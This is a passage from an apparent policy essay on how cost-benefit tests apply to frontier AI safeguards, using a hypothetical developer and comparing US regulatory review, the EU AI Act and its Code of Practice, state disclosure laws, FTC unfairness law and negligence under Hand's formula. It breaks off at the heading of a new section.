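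An AI regulator would face the same choice. Suppose the invented safeguard, meant to prevent a catastrophe, also stops $150 million of ordinary fraud a year. Counting the fraud would raise the safeguard's benefits in version A from $65 million to $215 million, enough for it to pass. If the regulator counted only catastrophe, the safeguard would fail. Leaving out the fraud seems hard to defend, because preventing it helps people just as much whatever the safeguard was for.

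### Benefits without a price

On 12 January 2026 the EPA also stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, starting with its analysis for a rule on combustion turbines, according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) reported that the agency had put a dollar value on such benefits for years. Under President Joe Biden, the agency expected a tighter limit on fine particles to prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths by 2032 and to bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent, according to Carrier Management (2026).

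The EPA now says those figures gave people "a false sense of precision". A spokesperson told Axios that the agency could leave out the dollar value of health benefits without ignoring them (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026). The agency promised to put a dollar value on them again once its models met "rigorous" standards.

The EPA says its earlier estimates lacked ranges, so the complaint about precision may be fair. The agency could have fixed this by publishing ranges, and OMB's guidance already calls for a probability analysis of the largest rules. When costs are given in dollars and benefits are not, a reader who adds up the dollars counts the benefits as zero, which is almost certainly wrong. Even if the $77 estimate were ten times too high, each dollar spent would still bring $7.70 in benefits.

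The same reasoning would weaken the case for an AI rule even more. An agency that finds the evidence linking fine particles to heart and lung disease too weak to put a monetary value on the harm could hardly put one on an AI catastrophe, which nobody has observed. It could still estimate the developer's costs.

Courts may limit this approach. Environmental groups and a coalition of states sued over the mercury repeal in March 2026, and the D.C. Circuit has combined the two cases. The Supreme Court has held that an agency acts unlawfully if it entirely fails to consider an important aspect of a problem. But Jeff Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under President George W. Bush, said in comments republished by Bracewell (2026) that courts have not told the agency how to weigh costs against benefits.

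### Ten old rules for each new one

Trump's January 2025 order, the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, restored the old circular. It also requires an agency that proposes a new rule to name at least ten existing rules to repeal, unless a law forbids it. For fiscal year 2025, the total cost of new rules, minus savings from repeals, had to be "significantly less than zero". For later years, OMB gives each agency a cost allowance, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Trump Administration Institutes "10-to-1" Deregulation Rule*.

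This budget limits costs, and a rule's benefits do not enlarge it. In version B, where the accident kills a million people, the safeguard prevents $6.5 billion of harm a year for $200 million. The regulator would still need to fit the $200 million within its allowance or offset it with savings from rules it repealed. A new AI agency would have few old rules to repeal.

How much the order constrains agencies is uncertain. Trump imposed similar caps in his first term, and the GAO later found that they had changed little. Agencies would probably have completed eight of the nine deregulatory actions it examined without them. The second-term effort is bigger. The Spokesman-Review's *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline* reported in July 2026 that the administration planned 702 repeals on top of 752 it had completed since the previous October. A White House official expected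 agencies to meet the ten-for-one goal that year. Liberal groups disputed the projected savings of $1.5 trillion because they thought the figure did not fully account for lost benefits.

### Could the review stop a rule on frontier AI?

In 2024 there was good reason to think that cost-benefit analysis would seldom decide whether a rule went ahead. OIRA blocked few rules, and when a president wanted a rule, politics usually outweighed the analysis. Many analyses were also too incomplete to settle the question. Agencies had put figures on at least some costs and some benefits for only 37 of 167 major rules sampled from 2015 to 2018.

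Courts were lenient too, and required little more than a reason for an agency's choices. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit upheld a rule that collected data to help prevent financial crises, although the regulator had put no figure on the benefit. The judges wrote that the law "does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". Cass Sunstein, a law professor who once ran OIRA, thought courts should accept a rule against financial crises without a figure for its benefit, even if the rule cost $600 million. An AI catastrophe is a similar case because it would be rare and enormous, and there is no reliable record from which to estimate its likelihood.

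All of that predates the changes of 2025 and 2026. If an agency would be allowed to adopt an AI rule without putting a dollar value on its benefits, another agency might also be allowed to repeal one without putting a dollar value on what the public loses. OIRA also oversees more agencies now. After the Supreme Court ruled in mid-2026 that the president could remove the heads of formerly independent agencies at will, dozens of those agencies had to start coordinating their rules with OIRA. Before that, Congress could have expected an independent AI regulator to avoid most of OIRA's review.

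Judges might also examine agencies' reasoning more closely, as some lawyers expect, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Judges have thrown out careless work before. By one count, the first Trump administration had lost nearly 90% of its regulatory cases by July 2019, compared with about 30% for a typical administration. So the review is unlikely to stop an AI rule that the president supports, but it gives an administration that opposes one several ways to stop or undo it.

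### The guess about the disaster decides the result

Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the full safeguard fails in version A and passes in version B, where its benefits are about 32 times its costs. An analyst should also compare it with the lighter safeguard and choose the one whose benefits exceed its costs by more. In version A that is the lighter safeguard, which provides $52 million in benefits for $50 million. In version B it is the full safeguard, because its added benefit over the lighter one easily exceeds its added cost.

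Nobody would know in advance which version was true. A cautious analyst might assume that most accidents would kill 10,000 people and a few would kill a million. The table shows how the result changes with the share of very large accidents. In every row, the yearly chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000 without the safeguard and 1 in 2,000 with it.

| Share of accidents that kill a million | Expected deaths avoided a year | Value at $13 million each | Against a cost of $200 million |
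|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | $65 million | Fails |
| 1% | 10 | $129 million | Fails |
| 2% | 15 | $194 million | Just fails |
| 3% | 20 | $258 million | Passes |
| All | 500 | $6.5 billion | Passes |

The safeguard fails the comparison at 2% and passes at 3%, and no test of a model could distinguish between those two figures. The cost estimate may also be wrong, but the answers in the top and bottom rows would be the same at $150 million or $300 million. A developer that wanted to avoid the safeguard could argue that the worst case was slightly less likely, without changing its cost estimate.

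The result also depends on whose lives the analyst counts. If the million deaths fell evenly across the world, about 4% of the victims would be American. If the analyst counted only Americans, the safeguard in version B would avoid about 21 expected deaths a year, worth $268 million, which is about 1.3 times its cost instead of 32 times. Shulman and Thornley note that American analysts under Biden counted harm to foreigners when they priced carbon emissions, and see a case for doing the same with catastrophes. That case seems strong when American companies would be creating the danger.

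### Working backwards from the cost

Analysts who cannot estimate a benefit often use break-even analysis. They work out how large the benefit would have to be to match the cost, then ask whether a benefit that large is believable. The hypothetical safeguard costs $200 million, so at $13 million a life it has to avoid about 15.4 expected deaths a year to break even.

In version A, the safeguard would have to cut the yearly chance of an accident by about 15 in 10,000. The total chance is only 10 in 10,000, so even a perfect safeguard would not be worth $200 million. In version B, a cut of 1 in 65,000 would be enough. The example assumes a cut of 1 in 2,000, so the safeguard would still pass if that estimate were 30 times too high. The regulator only has to persuade people that the true figure is above 1 in 65,000, which is much easier than defending 1 in 2,000.

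The EPA estimated that its mercury repeal would save $69 million to $78 million a year, but it put no dollar value on the health effects. It could have calculated how many deaths the tighter limits would need to prevent to match those savings. At $13 million a life, the answer is five or six a year. The repeal is therefore worthwhile only if the limits would have prevented fewer than about six deaths a year, and fewer still if illness counts. Someone who distrusts the EPA's old models could still judge whether that is likely.

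Break-even analysis is much less useful for extinction. If an accident would kill all eight billion people, the $200 million safeguard would break even if it cut the yearly chance of that accident by about 1 in 520 million. Neither a developer nor a regulator could prove whether a safeguard's effect was larger or smaller than that. Nearly every proposal would pass on paper, including useless ones. For dangers of that size, evidence that the measure works matters more to the regulator than a price for the harm.

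### How much should a society spend?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies the official value of a life, $10 million, to the whole economy. At that value, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. GDP, the country's yearly output, is about $85,000 per American, so avoiding a 1% risk is worth more than a year's output. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, Jones suggests that spending 5% to 10% of income a year could be appropriate, before allowing for how well the spending works.

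Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by reducing their activity to avoid it. Many experts put the risk from AI at least as high. The comparison shows only that people have accepted costs of this size to avoid a danger of this size, and Jones does not claim that 4% was the right response to Covid.

In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction, which arrives once, at the end of a period of about ten years. At the best level of spending, the ratio of safety spending to consumption equals three numbers multiplied together:

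- the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%;
- the size of the risk;
- the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

Jones's cautious figures are 0.01, 1% and 180, which give 1.8%. The 180 is $10 million divided by average yearly consumption of $56,000.

The full model needs more assumptions. Its baseline case assumes a 1% risk, of which spending can remove at most half. A whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, a second year's GDP half of what was left, and so on. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best level is 8.3%. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, it is 5.9%. Adding some concern for future generations raises the baseline level to 29.5%.

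Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random values for the uncertain figures. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in most of the others, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. These proportions depend on the ranges he chose, so they don't mean there is a one-in-three chance that safety spending is useless. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year. That is nearly eight times the invented developer's revenue, so only a whole country could spend that much.

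The high figures are difficult to reconcile with the value Jones places on a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. It cuts the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 to someone who would pay $100,000 to avoid a full point. In the equations of the March 2025 draft, Jones seems to count ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost. If all ten years counted as a cost, the best amount to spend in the baseline case would be zero, since even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

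The 40 cents depends on an assumption about how well spending works, which nobody has measured, so it does not prove that societies already spend enough. Jones chose a smooth curve on which spending a year's entire GDP does a moderate amount of good. If the first few billion dollars of safety work achieve much more than this curve implies, as they might in a field where spending is still small, a large increase would still be worth its cost. Evidence about particular safeguards would improve the model most.

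### A package of measures against catastrophe

Shulman and Thornley reached a similar conclusion with a simpler method. They considered how much the US government should spend on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using published estimates, they put the chance of one in the next decade at about 1.85%, which gives each American about a 1% chance of dying in one.

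They propose a package of measures, including better vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new diseases, nuclear agreements and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the chance of catastrophe by at least a tenth of a percentage point. The steps are:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people, so the package cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
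2. Across 330 million Americans, that avoids 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, discounting at 7% reduces it to $646 billion.

The package's benefits are about 1.6 times its cost, under assumptions that are mostly unfavorable to it. Shulman and Thornley think half a percentage point is a better estimate of how much it would reduce the risk. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the argument doesn't depend on concern for distant generations.

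The weak point is the assumption that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. They defend it by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds consistent with what we know, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That claim is modest, but it is a judgement. The package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 points, so the cautious version has little room for error.

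Shulman and Thornley are also far more optimistic than Jones about how much spending can reduce the risk. In Jones's baseline case, $400 billion, about 1.4% of one year's American GDP, would cut the risk by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect a reduction at least 20 times as large. They consider specific measures, some of them cheap, while Jones applies a general curve to spending. Only about $10 billion of their package is for AI, so most of their case depends on measures against pandemics and nuclear war.

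### Objections and replies

Critics can object that no data exist for the probability. Shulman and Thornley admit that AI researchers' answers in one survey shifted implausibly when the questions changed slightly. They reply that the estimates need not be accurate, because it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value. This reply is good in version B, where the safeguard passes even if the estimate is 30 times too high. It is weaker for a safeguard whose effect nobody has tested, because a large danger does not make an ineffective measure useful. A developer may reasonably ask for evidence that a safeguard works, but the regulator can fairly answer that the developer is the one able to run the tests.

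Others doubt that the official value of a life should be applied to extinction. The economist Judith Chevalier accepts that society should invest significantly against AI risk, but points out that governments don't act as if preventing extinction were worth $10 million a person. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) examines American spending on deflecting asteroids. She estimates that about $3 billion cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 12 in a million. That is about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that she takes as Jones's benchmark. One explanation is that people mind extinction less than the same number of individual deaths. Another is that the public cannot judge whether spending on such a small probability is adequate. Chevalier also suspects that countries leave the work to one another, since deflecting an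 asteroid protects everyone. Only the first explanation is a reason to doubt the official value, and it fits poorly with a survey she cites, in which 60% of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority.

A reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025), an online post about Jones's paper, raised a different problem, that some charities save lives for far less than $10 million each. If a charity could prevent a death for $10,000, the $200 million that the safeguard costs each year would save 20,000 people, 40 times as many as the safeguard would save in version B. A philanthropist or a government with a fixed budget should take this seriously, but it is a poor reason to excuse a developer from paying for the safeguard, because the developer would keep the money. The catastrophe package also does fairly well when life is valued at less. Shulman and Thornley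 calculate that at $100,000 for each year of healthy life, closer to the thresholds used for medical treatment, its benefit is still about $412 billion. At the older threshold of $50,000, the package as a whole would fail, though they believe many of its parts would pass.

Delay raises the hardest objection, because a safeguard that delays a useful model also delays its benefits. Cost-benefit analysis counts this loss, which can include lives, against the rule. Britain's HSE lets a company count little more than the interest on postponed income, but an American analyst would also consider what the public lost. Jones found in earlier work that accepting a fairly large risk of extinction could be worthwhile if AI made people live longer.

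About 6.5% of Americans will die over the next decade from causes other than a global catastrophe, or roughly 0.65% a year. If an AI model would halve that rate on release, each month of delay would add about 1 in 3,700 to the average American's risk of death. The hypothetical safeguard in version B cuts each person's risk by only about 1 in 16 million a year, so it would do far more harm than good if it delayed the model by a single month.

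Nobody has evidence that the next model would deliver the promised cures. Medical discoveries need trials and factories as well as ideas, and a rival's model might bring the same benefits in the meantime. A regulator that demands evidence for the probability of a catastrophe should demand it for the cures too. Jones's two results are also compatible, because someone willing to accept a risk in exchange for a longer life would still pay to reduce that risk. Many safeguards, such as monitoring a model already on sale or guarding it against theft, don't delay anyone's access to it, so the lost benefits count mainly against long tests before release and pauses in training.

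## Which cost tests AI developers face today

The new AI laws barely mention cost, but two American rules that judges and Congress developed long before modern AI openly allow a frontier developer to argue that it refused a safeguard because of its cost.

| Rule | Can a developer plead cost? | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Not openly, because the limit is what is technically feasible | The developer must document that the remaining risk is acceptable |
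| EU duties for the most capable models | Mainly to choose a cheaper method that protects equally well | The developer must justify its decision to EU officials |
| Disclosure laws in California and New York | It has little need to, because it largely sets its own spending | The state must show that the developer broke its disclosure duties |
| US ban on unfair business practices | Yes, as far as consumers would bear the cost | The Federal Trade Commission must prove the harm outweighs the benefits |
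| US negligence law | Yes, if the precaution costs more than the harm it avoids | The victim must prove carelessness, usually after the accident |

The table omits the White House accord of September 2026, which is voluntary and gives a court nothing to enforce.

### Europe's rule for high-risk uses

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets heavy duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. These duties fall mainly on the system's provider, so they apply to a frontier developer when it supplies such a system itself.

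The European Commission's *Article 9*, the text in force, requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". The provider must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article never mentions cost. Unlike OSHA's feasibility test, which is both technical and economic, Article 9's test is only technical. As worded, it does not let a provider avoid a measure by showing that the measure would wipe out its profit.

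The wording is a compromise. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), the legal scholars Fraser and Bello y Villarino compared the Commission's draft with the changes the European Parliament wanted. The table adds the final law to their comparison.

| Point | Commission's draft, 2021 | Parliament's amendments, 2023 | Law in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far to reduce risk | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
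| What risk may remain | Risk judged acceptable | Risk "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | Risk judged acceptable |
| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | No | Yes | No |

Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought the Commission's draft was unworkable because it did not allow for cost. They pointed to medical devices, where the Commission had objected in 2010 to a safety standard that let manufacturers consider cost. The standards body then clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce risks without regard to "economic considerations". The organisations that certify devices complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost analysis in a separate document.

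That advice shows the danger of banning the cost argument without saying how much safety is enough. Firms still consider cost, but the regulator can no longer see or check their calculations. British companies, by contrast, must show their figures to claim gross disproportion.

Legal scholars disagree about whether the final version of Article 9 of the EU AI Act permits cost-benefit analysis. Some think legislators allowed it by dropping "as far as possible", and that it suits the Act's aim of supporting innovation. Others see no basis in the final text for weighing a system's risks against its usefulness. The drafting history supports the second view, because Parliament proposed wording that would have invited this comparison and the final law omits it. But Article 9 also requires "appropriate" measures, and it covers only risks that developers can "reasonably" mitigate through design or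 technical information. In *Michigan v. EPA*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that an agency told to do what was "appropriate" had to consider cost. That decision does not bind European judges, but they may have to interpret the same word.

Some limit seems necessary, because engineers can nearly always add another test or filter. A strict reading of "technically feasible" would require the invented developer to spend $150 million on the last step even in version A, where that step avoids one expected death a year. The limit fits most naturally in the word "acceptable", which would let a developer argue that the remaining risk is small, but not that its finances are weak.

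### Relief by postponement

These duties do not apply yet. The original deadline for many high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but in June the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed it. The law took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products.

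Cost was part of the case for delay. ACT, a trade association for small technology firms, had told policymakers that the duties were disproportionate for small companies. In its *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026), ACT welcomed the Omnibus for addressing several of its concerns. The European Commission gave a broader reason, citing "implementation challenges" revealed by consultations during 2025.

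The Commission expected to save businesses €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications. The AI law is one part of a larger package on digital rules, so the €5 billion may not all come from AI. The figure also covers only savings, and a full comparison would include any harm that the postponed duties would have prevented during the delay. AI CERTs also reported that civil-society lawyers feared broad exceptions would weaken accountability.

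This treats cost arguments differently from every test described so far. A firm that seeks an exemption has to show something about its own plant or product. Here the legislators gave the same extra time to companies that could have complied and companies that could not, and no firm had to show its accounts. OSHA also gave extra years to meet its lead limit, but it set the time industry by industry.

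The Omnibus also made some rules stricter. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, lists new bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans, which work like a safety floor, take effect on 2 December 2026.

### Europe's rules for the most capable models

A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold that the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes as under review. The developer must test the model and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" (the law's text, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article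 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*).

Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote a Code of Practice that offers one way to comply. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs said they had drafted the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

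The Code is voluntary, so a company that finds it too expensive can leave it. But under *Article 55*, a company that neither follows an approved code nor meets a European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could demand information or recall a model.

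The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains a principle of proportionality that makes the depth of testing and documentation proportionate to the risk. Unlike the British test, this principle does not compare the cost of a measure with its benefit. The Code also defines "appropriate" measures as those suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, with no reference to expense.

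A developer that follows the Code decides whether to go ahead with a model in four steps:

1. It sets levels of danger for each systemic risk, mainly by what the model can do, and explains why its criteria keep the risk acceptable.
2. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be.
3. It adds a safety margin for what the tests may have missed and for safeguards that may fail.
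4. If the risk is still not acceptable, it may not proceed. It has to add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess the risk again.

This resembles a safety floor, except that the developer proposes the level. Suppose the invented developer's criteria accept a yearly accident chance of up to 6 in 10,000. The lighter safeguard brings the chance down to exactly 6 in 10,000, which leaves no safety margin, so the developer would need the full safeguard or something in between. If it had set the limit at 20 in 10,000, its present risk of 10 in 10,000 would already be well below it, and the developer would not have to buy any safeguard. So although the developer cannot use the $200 million cost as a reason when it applies the criteria, it can consider that cost when it writes them.

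The main check on this is the justification that the developer must send to the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, normally by the time the model goes on the market. Officials receive it unredacted, except where national security laws require redactions. They would need the expertise to see that a limit is too loose. The Code's chairs thought the AI Office had too few staff and wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people.

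The Code allows for cost in some narrower ways. A developer may use a different, cheaper method if it can show equal or better safety. Smaller companies may write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help, but they still may not proceed with a model whose risk is unacceptable.

The Code also exempts developers from its security commitment for any model less capable than one whose parameters, the numbers that make it work, are free to download. A thief has little reason to steal the weaker model when a better one is free. The drafters accepted one form of the competition claim, that a safeguard is pointless because of what others have already released. The developer has to show that the stronger public model exists, which is much easier to check than a forecast that customers will leave.

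The Code also requires some spending directly. A company's board must oversee the allocation of staff, money and computing power to the people who manage systemic risk, in amounts appropriate to that risk. Testing teams need adequate computing budgets, and the drafters considered at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests. Because the required spending depends on how dangerous the model is, a developer could not justify spending less to an inspector by citing poor financial results.

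A developer would also struggle to argue that the usual measures are impossible. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures, including incident reporting and outside audits before release. At least 91% judged each measure technically feasible. These are opinions, and a technically feasible measure may still be unaffordable, but the European rules do not use affordability as the test.

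### American states: publish a plan and keep to it

California came close to making cost a central issue for courts when its legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued for damages. Because "reasonable care" is a negligence standard, a developer could have argued that a precaution cost more than it was worth. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

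SB 53, which he signed a year later, relies on disclosure instead. As signed, it requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, to report serious safety incidents to the state, and not to make false statements about its risks. It does not set an amount of safety spending or a maximum level of risk. If a developer decides that a safeguard is too expensive, it can leave it out of the framework. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification.

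Under the law, a developer that promises a safeguard and then quietly drops it faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. The hypothetical developer would save $50 million a year by dropping the lighter safeguard, so a single fine would take back at most 2% of one year's saving. The prospect of embarrassment, or of a lawsuit after an accident, would probably deter it more.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the word "unreasonable" would have invited arguments about cost. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a law closer to California's, based on published safety plans and incident reports. Mondaq reported in April 2026 that the law would take effect on 1 January 2027.

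A state can go further and require an outside audit, which the developer has to pay for. But an auditor who only checks whether the developer followed its own plan cannot object that the plan is too cheap. An audit leads to more spending on safety only if the auditor judges the developer against an outside standard or publishes findings that embarrass it.

Lawmakers have mostly addressed affordability by limiting which companies the rules cover. SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A late amendment to SB 1047 would have limited the bill to models that cost at least $100 million in computing to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose choosing companies by characteristics such as their yearly spending on AI research, instead of by model size. They estimate that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems. A company that can spend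 $1 billion on research has little basis for saying it cannot afford to write a safety report. But such thresholds leave out a small company with a dangerous model, which may need regulation most.

### The ban on unfair business practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, can act against an AI developer without an AI-specific statute because the FTC Act forbids unfair business practices. Under a definition Congress adopted in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

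The third condition makes this a cost test, and the FTC has applied it to companies that guarded personal data badly. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole payment card details from more than 600,000 customers. Wyndham argued that the FTC had no power to police its security. A federal appeals court let the FTC's case proceed in 2015 and described the test as a cost-benefit analysis, in which judges would consider how likely and how large the harm was at the existing level of security, and what better security would cost consumers.

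The cost therefore counts only to the extent that consumers would bear it, through higher prices or a worse product. Suppose an AI developer could prevent $60 million of expected fraud against its customers by spending $20 million on its login system. Even if it passed on the whole cost, its customers would be $40 million better off, so saving the $20 million would not excuse the weak security. If the fix cost $100 million instead, the developer would have a good defence.

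The FTC must prove all three conditions and also specify the remedy precisely. In 2018 another appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required a reasonable security programme without saying what the laboratory had to do. An order telling an AI developer to "take reasonable care" could fail for the same reason. An order requiring a particular kind of monitoring would be easier to defend in court but could soon be out of date.

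An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An inquiry is not a finding that anyone broke the law. If the agency brought a case, the test would suit stolen chat records or fraud better than a mass-casualty attack, because it focuses on whether a product's users could have avoided an injury. Most victims of such an attack might never have used the model.

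### Hand's formula

Negligence law applies to nearly everyone in the United States, including AI developers. People who suffer harm can sue a company that failed to take reasonable care, and a judge or jury decides what care was reasonable.

Following industry practice is not a complete defence. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio. The court found the owner careless, even though few tugs carried radios at the time, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary AI standards could also have legal force, since a court may use them to decide what counts as reasonable practice. A developer could then lose a case for ignoring a standard that no law required it to follow.

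Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the tugboat decision, turned its reasoning into a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. Under the formula, a person who skips a precaution is negligent if the burden of the precaution (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L). Judges rarely ask juries to do the multiplication, but the formula remains the best-known statement of how cost affects whether someone is negligent.

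In version A, with 10,000 deaths at $13 million each, the loss is $130 billion. A safeguard that leaves some risk prevents only part of the expected loss, so its benefit depends on how much it reduces the probability.

| Precaution | Burden a year | Cut in yearly probability | Expected loss avoided a year | Negligent to skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter safeguard | $50 million | 4 in 10,000 | $52 million | Yes, just |
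| Last step to the full safeguard | $150 million | 1 in 10,000 | $13 million | No |
| Full safeguard as one purchase | $200 million | 5 in 10,000 | $65 million | No |

The burden of a safety measure should be compared with the expected harm it would avoid. The common mistake is to compare it with the whole expected loss, which is $130 million a year at the present 1 in 1,000 risk. The developer would then have to buy a $100 million measure that removed only a tenth of the risk and so avoided just $13 million of harm.

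Besides carelessness, the victims normally have to prove that the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented their injury. The lighter safeguard stops 4 of every 10 accidents, so without other evidence, the chance that it would have prevented this one is 40%, and the victims could lose even though the developer was negligent. Records of the accident could make the probability much higher, for example by showing that a filter in the lighter safeguard would have blocked the attacker's request. The developer keeps those records, so what it has to log and disclose can decide the case.

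Europe has no equivalent rule written for AI. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have defined a duty of care, but abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note. People harmed by AI there rely on national law and general product rules.

### Firms that cannot pay for the harm

Even if courts applied Hand's formula perfectly, a developer might still spend too little. Its owners can lose no more than the company is worth, so damages beyond that amount do not affect their decisions. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), law student Ben Gil Friedman notes that Covid-19 may have cost the United States $16 trillion and Hurricane Katrina about $125 billion. He thinks no AI company could pay for a disaster on that scale.

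Suppose the invented developer is worth $100 billion and would lose all of it after an accident. The table shows its decision about the lighter safeguard, which costs $50 million a year.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Damages after an accident, at $13 million a death | $130 billion | $13 trillion |
| Most that the developer can pay | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Yearly value of the safeguard to everyone | $52 million | $5.2 billion |
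| Yearly value to the developer | $40 million | $40 million |

In both versions a court would find the developer negligent for skipping the safeguard, and the developer saves $10 million a year by skipping it. Its incentive to do so is the same even though the danger is a hundred times greater in version B.

A more valuable developer has more reason to buy safeguards to protect itself. One worth at least $125 billion would buy the lighter safeguard, and one worth $400 billion would break even on the full safeguard in version B. The largest AI companies may therefore have strong reasons of their own to prevent a disaster, but those reasons stop growing once the harm exceeds what they own. Owners may also expect to avoid a lawsuit or to sell their shares before a disaster, which would weaken the incentive further.

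Friedman proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe it cannot pay for, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. Each would pay according to how risky it is, judged by factors such as computing power and revenue. States already use a similar arrangement for failed insurance companies. He expects developers to watch one another and share safety tools, because a rival's accident would cost them money.

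With four developers worth $100 billion each, the proposal would work fairly well in version A. The other three would cover the missing $30 billion, so the lighter safeguard would save them a combined $12 million a year. Adding the first developer's $40 million gives $52 million, the full value of the safeguard. But the first developer's exposure would not change, so the others would have to pay it at least $10 million a year or pressure it in some other way. Competitors may not manage that, and Friedman suggests an explicit exemption from competition law to help them cooperate.

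In version B the four companies together could pay only $400 billion of the $13 trillion, about 3%. The lighter safeguard would now save the group $160 million a year, easily enough to justify it. But the last step would cost $150 million and save them only $40 million, although it is worth $1.3 billion to everyone. Friedman doesn't present the scheme as a complete solution, and he accepts that it depends on courts finding the responsible company liable.

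In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident to its available insurance, as Kierans and colleagues explain. This lets victims claim quickly, but it gives reactor owners less financial reason to prevent a very large accident. The nuclear regulator's minimum safety requirements partly make up for this because they apply before any accident. Frontier AI developers in the United States face no such federal requirements, so little in American law requires them to spend more on safety than their own potential losses would justify.

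## How industrial polluters win exemptions by pleading cost or unavailable technology

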